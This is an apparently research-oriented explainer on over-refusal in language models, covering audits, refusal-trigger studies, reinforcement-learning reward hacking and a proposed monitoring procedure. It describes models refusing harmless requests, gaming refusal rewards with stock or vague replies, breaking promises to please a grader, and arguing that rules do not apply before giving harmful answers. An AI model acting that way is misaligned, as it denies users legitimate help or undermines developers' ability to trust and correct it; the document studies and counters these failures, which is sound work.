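Over-refusal was much easier to grade than harmful compliance. The audit used two judges, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, and their rates correlated at 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. One judge flagged 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to toxic prompts about demographic groups as unsafe, and the other flagged 1.12%. Most of their disagreements involved disclaimers or indirect help. A human annotator reviewed 50 disputed cases to determine which judge was better, but reportedly agreed with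 one judge in 47 cases and with the other in 41, which is impossible if the judges had given different labels in all 50.

An average refusal rate can also hide differences between demographic groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in this demographic test, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. The older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish.

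All the models in the audit are small or old by current standards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives both rates for newer models. Anthropic tested clearly harmful and clearly harmless single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran each model through the API without standing instructions, and on claude.ai with the product's usual instructions.

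| Model | Harmless refused, API | Harmful handled safely, API | Harmless refused, claude.ai | Harmful handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 94.67% | 0.34% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 96.34% | 0.47% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 96.67% | 1.54% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 96.94% | 0.59% | 99.54% |

The instructions on claude.ai made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, this trade-off looks worthwhile, since the share of harmful requests it handled badly fell from 5.3% to 0.5%, and it still refused only about one harmless request in 300. A refusal rate of zero means that these harmless prompts have become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones.

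Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal drugs. The responses were a mild form of leaking refusal, and would all have passed a test that only counted refusals. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details on making an injection safer. Many of the responses discouraged drug use, but Anthropic deliberately grades them strictly.

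Avoiding unnecessary refusals is harder in coding than these single questions suggest. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI has reported fewer unnecessary refusals for GPT-6 Astra. Because developers choose their own harmless prompts, such results can show progress within one company's models but can't be used to rank companies.

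The rates in the table also leave out the effect of the separate classifiers that screen requests to Fable 5.1, because Anthropic turned them off for these tests. Fable 5.1 is the public version of a model that vetted organisations can use, with looser safeguards, as Mythos 5.1. On most interfaces, a cybersecurity request that the classifiers flag goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer, though it may be worse, and the statistics don't record a refusal. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's benchmark table shows that the safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. To measure over-refusal in a finished product, a developer has to count blocked and diverted requests as well as the model's own refusals.

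### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusal

Safety training usually pairs a harmful request with a refusal, but most of the words in such a request are harmless. Suppose a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as customers. Only the deception is objectionable, but training makes refusal more likely after the whole text, including ordinary phrases like "can you help me" and "create a video". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these harmless cues "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

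Developers try to prevent this by mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers. The training loss is then

L = α × Σ loss(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) × Σ loss(harmless request, answer)

where α sets the weight of the refusals. The second term should teach the model that "create a video" is fine. But if the harmless examples are about recipes and geography, nothing in the data tells the model what to do with a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. Refusing because of the deception and refusing because of the video would both fit the training examples.

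Lu and colleagues describe how refusal spreads from one request to another. After a training step on request x, the probability of refusing another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity K(x′, x), which measures how much the two requests depend on the same weights. If the similarity is high, training the model to refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′.

They measured K during safety training, using 25 toxic prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sounded toxic and 25 ordinary ones. The toxic and toxic-sounding prompts were very similar by this measure, and training barely changed that. Trained on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B learned to reject more than 90% of toxic prompts but also rejected over 20% of the harmless ones that sounded toxic. The two rates rose together during training. So errors that are uncorrelated across the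 audit's 21 models can be closely linked within one model, at least under this kind of training. In a smaller model, the probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms was about 10% for part of the training.

In March 2026, Xue and colleagues tested the trigger account more directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove only the harmful part. A request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving documents legally. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it. They then made three more versions, each less similar to the original, and measured how often a Llama-3 model without its original safety training refused them.

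| Harmless request | Before safety training | Trained on refusals only (α = 1) | Mostly weighted to harmless examples (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Reworded | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The column for α = 1 is weak evidence for triggers, because a model that has seen only refusals may refuse anything. The last column is better evidence, because training also included harmless examples. Refusals there fell from 71% to 45% as the requests grew less like the harmful ones. Rewording alone made almost no difference, so the model was responding to more than exact phrases. The researchers also compared a Llama-2 model's internal activity on ordinary requests. Its activity was closer to that for the triggers on requests it refused than on those it answered,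 although this model was trained with α = 1.

The obvious remedy is to train the model to answer the triggers. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 made from the triggers and got these results with the same Llama-3 model.

| Test | Before safety training | General harmless examples | Examples made from triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
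| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful requests not refused (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison model in the middle column does suspiciously badly. It refuses 96% of school maths problems after training on 22,000 harmless examples, so its training probably put too much weight on refusals. Lu and colleagues got much milder over-refusal from a similar mixture. The paper also says that its method reduced refusals to below the level before safety training. But in its results for ordinary fine-tuning, which cover two models and five harmless tests, refusals were above that level in nine of the ten cases and equal to it in the other.

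Safety also got slightly worse, though it is uncertain by how much because the researchers detected refusals by keyword, which misses leaking refusals. When they used harmless examples less similar to the triggers, the model refused 54.6% to 60.3% of ordinary requests instead of 21.1%, while the share of SORRY-Bench requests it failed to refuse fell from 8.0% to about 4%. The similarity of harmless examples to harmful ones therefore seems to matter more than their number, but similar examples also make the model slightly more willing to help with harm. Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern.

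### Separating the refusal from the reason

Safety training examples usually contain a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, September 2026) tested the effect of each part. The researchers took base models without safety training and fine-tuned each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. Only the responses to the harmful requests varied between versions. They contained both parts, the statement alone, or the reason alone. The reason-only responses were of two kinds, one naming the requested action ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") and the other referring only to "this kind of behavior".

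The table shows the share of prompts the models answered. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless prompts that sound harmful, while AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful ones.

| Model and training response | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, statement and reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
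| Llama-3.1-8B, reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reason naming the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, generic reason | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B, statement and reason | 49% | 55% | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, statement only | 56% | 53% | 5% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, reason only | 75% | 77% | 4% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B, reason naming the request | 83% | 85% | 6% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B, generic reason | 69% | 79% | 4% | 3% |

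Removing the statement raised the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that Llama answered from 39% to 71%, and naming the request raised it to 80%. The changes also made the models slightly less safe. With reasons alone, Llama's harmful compliance rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct and stayed at 2% on AdvBench. Mistral's rose on both tests, and reasons that named the request raised it from 1% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct and from 0% to 8% on AdvBench. A developer who could not accept that increase might prefer the generic reasons, which produced a smaller gain on harmless prompts but kept harmful compliance at 4% or below.

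Leaving out the statement did not increase average harmful compliance on four tougher sets of harmful requests, many of them disguised. Llama's average was 20% with reasons alone, 21% with both parts and 25% with the statement alone. For Mistral, the figures were 15%, 16% and 27%. The reason apparently contributes most to these models' safety, while the statement causes much of the over-refusal. General ability hardly changed.

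Repeated wording in safety responses is part of the problem. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every safety response, with no statement of refusal, cut the share of XSTest requests that Llama answered from 71% to 44%. Using 15 differently worded refusal statements instead of a fixed one raised the share from 39% to 55%. Moving the statement to the end of the response raised it to 60%. A fixed opening is easy for the model to predict, possibly from just an alarming word in the request.

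To test this, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to training requests that contained a particular word, such as "shoot" or "steal". They then gave the model 50 harmless prompts with the same word. The share of prompts it answered fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 64% to 52% for "steal", but only from 82% to 76% (three prompts) for "kill". For "money", the share fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the statement was attached to any of the other words, so the associations were not always specific to one word.

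The researchers also checked which words in XSTest's harmless prompts most affected the model's first token. For the model trained on reasons alone, they judged the influential words meaningful in 78 of 79 prompts. For the model trained on both parts, they judged them meaningful in only seven, and in 48 the influential words were risky-sounding ones.

These were small models with little training, and even the best failed to answer about a fifth of XSTest's harmless prompts properly, so the results are more useful for comparing training responses than for predicting refusal rates in a commercial model. But the effect also appeared without fine-tuning. When the researchers showed the Llama model a few example conversations instead of fine-tuning it, it answered 81% of XSTest's harmless prompts if the safety examples gave only reasons, and 52% if they also included the statement.

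### Poor judgment or poor expression

A model might refuse a harmless request because it mistakes the request for a harmful one, or because it has learned to refuse similar-looking requests regardless of whether it judges them harmful. The first problem calls for teaching the model to tell harmful and harmless requests apart, while the second calls for changing the responses it learns from.

Some evidence suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *What the model knows but does not say* describes a small medical test in which six harmful requests produced signs of a safety concern but no refusal. The test did not show the reverse, a refusal without a safety concern, which is what over-refusal by habit would be.

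Zhang and colleagues' results may be evidence that the model refuses some requests it doesn't represent as harmful, because their probe for harm flagged almost none of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the model refused 14% of them. But the probe examined the model's activity during the response, and a refusal contains nothing harmful to detect. A better test would apply the probe at the end of the request, before the model responds, and only to the harmless requests that the model then refuses.

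Lu and colleagues conclude from their similarity measurements that the model internally treats harmful prompts and prompts that only sound harmful as alike. This seems to suggest that poor judgment explains these refusals. They therefore add a stage before safety training that pushes the model's internal activity for the two kinds of prompt apart. However, they measure similarity by how training on one prompt affects the first token of the response to another, so two prompts can score high and still differ in some feature that the model could use to distinguish them.

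The experiment with statements and reasons suggests that such a feature often exists. Kim and Kim added no harmless prompts with alarming words, so their training data had no examples of how to tell these from harmful requests. They changed only the training responses to the same 256 harmful requests, and Llama answered twice as many of XSTest's harmless prompts. The base model must already have had much of the information needed to make the distinction, and training on a stock refusal led it to rely on something cruder. This probably explains a good part of the over-refusal in small models. It explains less when people disagree about which requests should be refused, as with dual-use requests in biology or security.

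### The case for caution and its costs

For such requests, some over-refusal may be the right policy. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and C the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

p > C / (C + H)

If a harmful answer is 10,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse whenever the chance that a request is harmful exceeds about 0.01%. It should therefore refuse a type of request that is harmless 999 times in 1,000, since the chance of harm is 0.1%. A test that counts those 999 refusals as errors would penalise the model for a sensible decision.

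Anthropic makes a version of this argument for Fable 5.1. With the safeguards off, the model wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in an older version of Firefox, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic therefore chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. The classifiers let users search for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often look. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs.

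The argument can fail if H is small or C is large. H should include only the harm that the answer adds, so it shrinks if the attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere. C can be large because the defensive work that Fable's classifiers sometimes block includes patching known vulnerabilities and responding to attacks in progress, where a delay can leave a system exposed. Fable 5.1 blocks much less of this work than Fable 5 did, but still more than Opus 5. These measurements count blocked work, and nobody has shown how many systems stayed vulnerable because of it.

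When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It blocks 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of the blocked requests are harmless. The developer can justify blocking that many harmless requests to prevent a catastrophe, but not on every topic that sounds as dangerous.

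In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Most of the earlier blocks prevented no harm if the remaining ones cover the dangerous requests, but the size of the cut alone can't show whether they do.

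Withholding health information can put someone at risk. Fable 5.1's details on safer injection counted against it in Anthropic's test, but a person who is going to inject anyway may be safer with that information. Refusal rates are also a poor measure of how well a model treats people in distress. On the API, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless single requests about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of longer simulated conversations. For example, it sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help. With claude.ai's instructions, the share of conversations it handled appropriately rose to 94%, although the margins of error were wide.

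A developer can reduce the downsides of caution without answering every doubtful request, for example by giving partial help that leaves out the dangerous detail or by considering who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes expanded verification programmes, through which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for the version with looser safeguards. A request from a known hospital laboratory is less likely to be harmful than the same words from a stranger, so verification changes p. It doesn't help students or independent researchers who cannot get verified, so over-refusal tests for the public version should include requests like theirs.

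## Watching what reinforcement learning does with a refusal reward

An over-refusal test on a finished model counts needless refusals but can't show which stage of training caused them. Supervised fine-tuning may have already caused them, as it did in Lu and colleagues' experiments. To find out whether reinforcement learning adds needless refusals or only leaves existing ones in place, a researcher has to compare the same model's responses to the same requests before and after that stage.

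### How a refusal habit can spread

In GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in most of the experiments below, the model writes a group of responses to one request, often eight. Each response then gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight responses to a request earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

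*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a small simulation that this process can spread a trait nobody rewarded. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the trait became more common when better actions tended to have it and less common when worse actions did. A trait that no action displayed could not change. Reinforcement learning can therefore create empty caution only if the model already refuses needlessly on occasion. It can then make those rare refusals common, including on requests that the model used to answer.

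*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives an example of the first step. A judge compared four responses to a harmless request, two at a time, and each response's reward was its number of wins, counting a tie as half a win. The best answer scored 2.5. A refusal came second with 2.0, ahead of two answers that ignored the files the model had been given, although the judge's instructions favoured helping in borderline cases. The average reward was 1.5, so GRPO, which reinforces responses that score above the group's average, would have made this refusal more likely.

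### Three rewards for the same task

In July 2026, Yao, Wang and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both images and text, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters (2B to 32B). Each request paired an image with a question, and the model had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning on 2,439 examples, 88% of them harmless, so the models already tended to answer when reinforcement learning began. They then applied reinforcement learning on 415 harmless and 234 risky requests.

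The outcome-only reward searches the response for refusal phrases and checks the result against the request's label. The answer-aware reward uses different point values, halves them, and adds up to three points for words shared with a reference answer. The table shows the points for refusing or answering, before halving.

| Request | Outcome-only: refuses | Outcome-only: answers | Answer-aware: refuses | Answer-aware: answers |
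|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Unclear | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

The third reward, called evidence-aware, builds on the answer-aware one. It adds points for mentioning things that appear in the image and subtracts points for words that match neither the image nor the reference.

Even the outcome-only reward gives points for answering harmless requests, so a model that was certain of the label would gain nothing by refusing them. The reward favours refusal when the model is unsure. If p is the probability that a request is risky, refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing earns more on average whenever p is above one third. On requests labelled unclear, refusing always earns 1.5 points more than answering.

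The outcome-only reward also ignores an answer's content, and all three rewards subtract 0.01 points per word. Under the outcome-only reward, a helpful 150-word answer to a harmless request earns 0.1 points, while a vague ten-word answer earns 1.5, with both scores including a small bonus for responses of more than five words. A model can therefore raise its reward by giving short, vague answers, without refusing anything.

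### What happened to the responses

Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model that was not used in training for this task, judged the responses. It received the image, the request, its risk label and a reference answer. It labelled a response as hacking if, for example, the response refused needlessly, gave a stock refusal or ignored the question. In a separate comparison, it scored the responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale of 0 to 10.

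Yao and colleagues report three main measures:

- The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained model's responses that the judge labels as hacking.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but only among responses that earn more training reward than the starting model's response to the same request.
- The worse rate is the share of responses that the judge scores lower than the starting model's.

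The table gives the results for clear requests.

| Model size | Hacking, outcome-only | Hacking, answer-aware | Hacking, evidence-aware | Worse than before, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% |

Under the outcome-only reward, larger models hacked less, but 54.9% of the 32B model's responses were still worse than before, so at least 37% of its responses must have become worse without counting as hacking. The length penalty may explain some of these by pushing the model towards shorter and less informative answers. The judge's average score fell by 0.98 points for the 2B model and 0.64 for the 32B model, while the training reward rose.

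The answer-aware reward cut the 32B model's hacking rate to 11.9% and the share of requests on which its responses became worse to 26.4%. Average scores rose at every model size, although by only 0.01 points at 8B. The 8B model's responses still became worse on 41.7% of requests, which the average alone doesn't show.

Adding image evidence to the reward did not help. The evidence-aware reward checks for matching words, so a response can earn reward by naming objects in the picture without using them to answer. The difference from the answer-aware reward is small, about seven responses out of 320 at 32B, but its direction is the same at all four model sizes. On a separate chart-reading task, where a model judged whether the response really used the image, adding evidence cut hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether extra evidence helps depends on how reliable the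 check is. That is plausible, but the comparison changed the task as well as the check.

Adding unclear requests to both training and testing made hacking more common. Under the outcome-only reward, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% at 2B and from 33.2% to 39.3% at 4B. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which scores refusing such requests higher than answering them. But the answer-aware reward scores answering higher, and hacking at 2B still rose almost as much, from 25.5% to 30.6%. The requests themselves probably account for part of the increase. The label is also disputable, because the reference responses answered these requests with a short safety note, and a refusal might be better under a more cautious policy.

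The hacking rate also depended on the algorithm. A stress test gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and usually −1 for anything else, whatever the request. GRPO produced hacking rates of 48% to 53% across the sizes tested, and RLOO produced 67% to 68%. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average of the others but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. If one response in eight gives the rewarded sentence and the others earn −1, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and only about 2.5 under GRPO, so RLOO reinforces the shortcut more strongly. A third algorithm, DAPO, went from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B, which makes it hard to recommend one algorithm for every size.

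### Separating new failures from old ones

A high hacking rate doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the harm, since the starting model may have failed on the same requests. The newly rewarded failure rate helps separate these inherited failures from new ones. If the trained model repeats the starting model's bad response, the reward stays the same and the response isn't counted. Inherited failures therefore make this rate lower than the overall hacking rate.

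Suppose a trained model gives 1,000 responses and 300 of them are hacking, an overall rate of 30%. If 400 responses earn more reward than before, and 180 of those are hacking, the newly rewarded failure rate is 45%. Put the other way round, 60% of the hacking responses gained reward, compared with 31% of the rest. In general,

newly rewarded failure rate / hacking rate = P(reward rose | hacking) / P(reward rose)

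A ratio above 1 means that hacking responses were more likely than others to have gained reward. The algorithm is designed to increase reward, and the increases are concentrated on responses that the judge rejects. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in the 2B and 32B models under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, though the gap was smaller under the answer-aware reward.

The measure doesn't check whether the starting model's response was also a failure, which limits it as evidence that training caused the damage. For example, a long needless refusal that training shortened would count as newly rewarded. A stricter version would count only requests on which the judge passed the old response and failed the new one. The worse rate partly makes up for the missing check because it compares the two responses directly. Together, the two measures are good evidence that training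 caused much of the damage.

It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers designed the outcome-only reward to be exploitable. The final judge was a model from the same family as the models it judged. It used reference answers from another Qwen model, which had also written the supervised fine-tuning examples. If the judge gave higher scores to responses resembling those references, it would favour the starting model over the trained one. It would also favour training with the answer-aware reward, which gives credit for shared words.

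The study documents over-refusal and stock phrases, but not leaking refusals, which go on to give harmful content. The outcome-only reward would give points to a leaking refusal because it only searches for phrases. But the length penalty would lower the score, so on a risky request a clean ten-word refusal earns 3.0 points and a 150-word leaking refusal earns 1.6. The judge's criteria for hacking did not mention harmful content either, so the study is a poor test of whether leaks can emerge.

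### Overcaution in text-only training

Training on text alone can produce the same empty caution. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B model to reason about requests before answering. In early runs they used only harmful prompts, and a classifier scored the harmfulness of each answer. The reward was 1 if the highest score across harm categories was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score. The reward soon levelled off, responses became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless prompts too.

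This classifier graded the content of a response, not whether it was worded as a refusal. Every harmless response to a harmful prompt earned the full reward, and a stock refusal was the easiest such response to learn. A better classifier would not have solved the problem, because no part of the training rewarded the model for answering anything.

Kim and colleagues then mixed in harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpful answers. As they raised the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, the model became safer but refused more and reasoned less. Including harmless prompts that sound harmful reduced refusals. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses three rewards on harmless prompts: one for recognising that the prompt is harmless, one for giving an answer consistent with that reasoning, and one for being useful.

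A reward model trained on human preferences can also cause the problem. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained 7B and 8B models with reward models based on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues had found a preference for evasion in these data. In one example, a user asks how to put out food for wild deer. The starting model gives sensible tips. After reinforcement learning, the model refuses, warns against harmful behaviour and repeatedly urges the user to seek support. When training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model answers normally.

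The deer example shows a needless refusal that the starting model did not give, but one example can't show how common such refusals are. The team had GPT-4 label three kinds of hacking (overcaution, repetition and going off topic) and combined them into one category, so the overall results don't give a separate rate for over-refusal.

None of these text-only studies shows refusals that leak harmful content emerging during training, but this is weak evidence that they won't, because the studies did not count them. Training would also favour leaking refusals only if they scored higher than clean ones. The greatest risk is probably a safety grader that misses leaks, combined with a second grader that rewards helpful detail on the same harmful requests. A safety grader that misses leaks is realistic, since Feng and colleagues found guard models that no longer recognise harmful content when a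 refusal precedes it.

Training can teach a model to combine harmful text and a refusal in one response if the reward favours both. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) deliberately rewarded harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer. They hoped that a model that explored a request's harmful meaning would tell harmful and harmless requests apart more reliably. They first used one combined reward for the whole response. The reasoning grew more harmful than intended, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately made training more stable. Because the harmful reasoning was rewarded on purpose, the experiment does not show that the combination would arise by accident.

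### Siding with the grader and arguing around the rules

A model can refuse a harmful request because of the harm or because it expects the grader to reward a refusal. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed.

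Both copies then attempted a coding task in which they had to promise not to use a certain tool, even though using it would let them finish. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if they said it rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

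The effect is more likely to come from a specific tendency to side with the grader than from later versions absorbing documents better. In related tests of coding style, it grew mainly when the grader was one of the two parties in conflict, and changed little otherwise. The tests covered coding and honesty, not refusals, so they don't show that models refuse harmful requests to please a grader. The same method could test that idea, using documents that disagree about whether the grader prefers refusals or answers.

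*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) examines what models write in their reasoning when training rewards harmful answers. The researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of written rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded harmful answers to one type of request. Rule training slowed the shift toward harmful answers but did not prevent it. After 60 steps, the rule-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model given the same rewards. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal.

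In the rule-trained models, 92% of harmful answers followed an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a crime was not violent, compared with only 34% in the original model. Such arguments are a useful warning sign, but an answer without one may still be harmful. Khursheed and colleagues call their reward very contrived because it was given directly for harmful answers, and they tested only one size of model. A reward occasionally given for a harmful answer by mistake would encourage such answers much less strongly.

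### A monitoring procedure

Before the run, the developer needs a fixed test set with separate groups of harmful, harmless and unclear requests, including harmless ones that sound harmful, and should save the starting model's responses to all of them. The test judge should be different from the training grader and should itself be checked on harmful responses worded as refusals. The developer can then run the test set on each saved version of the model and plot these curves.

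| Curves | Requests | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward and the test judge's score | Each group separately | The reward rises while the judge's score falls |
| Refusal rate and helpfulness | Harmless, including those that sound harmful | Refusals rise or helpfulness falls |
| Harmful content in refusals and in other responses | Harmful and unclear | Either rises, even if the total is steady |
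| Response length and share of stock refusals | Each group separately | Length collapses or stock refusals spread |
| Hacking rate and newly rewarded failure rate | Each group separately | The newly rewarded failure rate is higher |

Measuring only the safety of answers to harmful requests can miss important differences between training methods. In Kim and Kumar's experiment, three methods produced about equally safe answers, but two of them made the model less helpful on harmless prompts. To track stock refusals, Yao and colleagues count responses of at most 20 tokens that contain a refusal phrase, a check that takes little enough compute to run on every response.

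Miao and colleagues offer another early signal. Their reward model summarises each response as a list of numbers, s, and measures how far it lies from the starting model's responses:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here μ is the average of the starting model's responses and Σ describes how they vary. The method flags a response if fewer than about 1% of the starting model's responses would lie as far from μ. Stopping training when the share of flagged responses rose produced better models than using the usual drift penalty. However, the pattern did not appear in an ordinary reward model, and the method can't detect failures that resemble the starting model's responses.

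People should read the responses in which the reward rose and the judge's score fell, along with the old responses to the same requests. They should also read harmless requests that the model has started refusing, and harmful requests where the safety grader passed the refusal. They should check long refusals especially closely because these have more room to leak harmful details, but they should also read a random sample of short ones, since a single sentence can contain the harmful detail.

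When a model writes out its reasoning, reviewers should check it for passages about what a grader would reward or why a rule does not apply. Developers should keep the reasoning out of the reward, as Khursheed and colleagues did, because training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its intentions. Even then, Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, so reading the reasoning can supplement the curves but not replace them.

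The developer should stop the run if the training reward keeps rising while the judge's score falls or the model refuses more harmless requests, and reading the responses confirms that they have become worse. To check whether an increase in refusals is due to chance, the developer can count the harmless requests that the model newly refuses (b) and those it newly answers (c). If the model's overall tendency to refuse them hasn't changed, the two counts should be similar, and z = (b − c) / √(b + c) will seldom exceed 2. With 30 new refusals and 10 new answers, z is about 3.2. A developer who tests many versions will sometimes see a value above 2 by chance, so the increase should also appear in the next version before the developer stops the run.

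If reviewers confirm that the safety grader is rewarding refusals that leak seriously harmful content, the developer should stop training without waiting for a trend. Restoring an earlier version of the model is enough only if the developer also repairs the grader, which would otherwise reward the same leaks when training resumes.

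## Rewarding safe content instead of refusal

If the reward depends on refusing, training cannot teach a model to help, even if the grader catches every leak. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a method it calls safe-completion training, which bases the reward on the content of the response. Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as making the model as helpful as possible within the safety policy. A response can earn a high reward without refusing, and a refusal earns one only if it also gives the user something useful.

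### Judging the answer instead of the request

Safe-completion training keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For the first stage, a model given the safety policy writes the example answers. The instructions for writing these answers now offer three choices instead of the earlier two, which were to comply or to refuse.

| Response mode | When it applies | What the user gets |
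|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The request is harmless | A full answer |
| Safe-completion | The policy restricts the content but does not forbid it outright | General guidance without operational detail |
| Refusal with redirection | The model cannot safely meet any part of the request | A polite refusal, a brief reason and constructive alternatives |

OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Previously, the model had to refuse any request that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The test is now whether a response provides "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. Detailed procedures, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas can all do this. A user who asks which methods car thieves find most effective can now get a broad overview of well-known ones, but no usable detail.

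If a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should politely refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

The change is meant to address inconsistencies like o3's handling of the two fireworks requests. In the published excerpts of its reasoning, o3 goes straight to planning the calculation when the wording is neutral, but discusses weapons policy and refuses when the wording is suspicious. Given the neutral wording, GPT-5 declined to supply the technical values, directed the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's documentation, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. Yuan and colleagues print no GPT-5 response to the suspicious wording, so the example shows a safer answer to one request but doesn't show that GPT-5 treats the two alike.

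GPT-5's reply begins with "Sorry", so a phrase matcher would label it a refusal, just like o3's one-line apology.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

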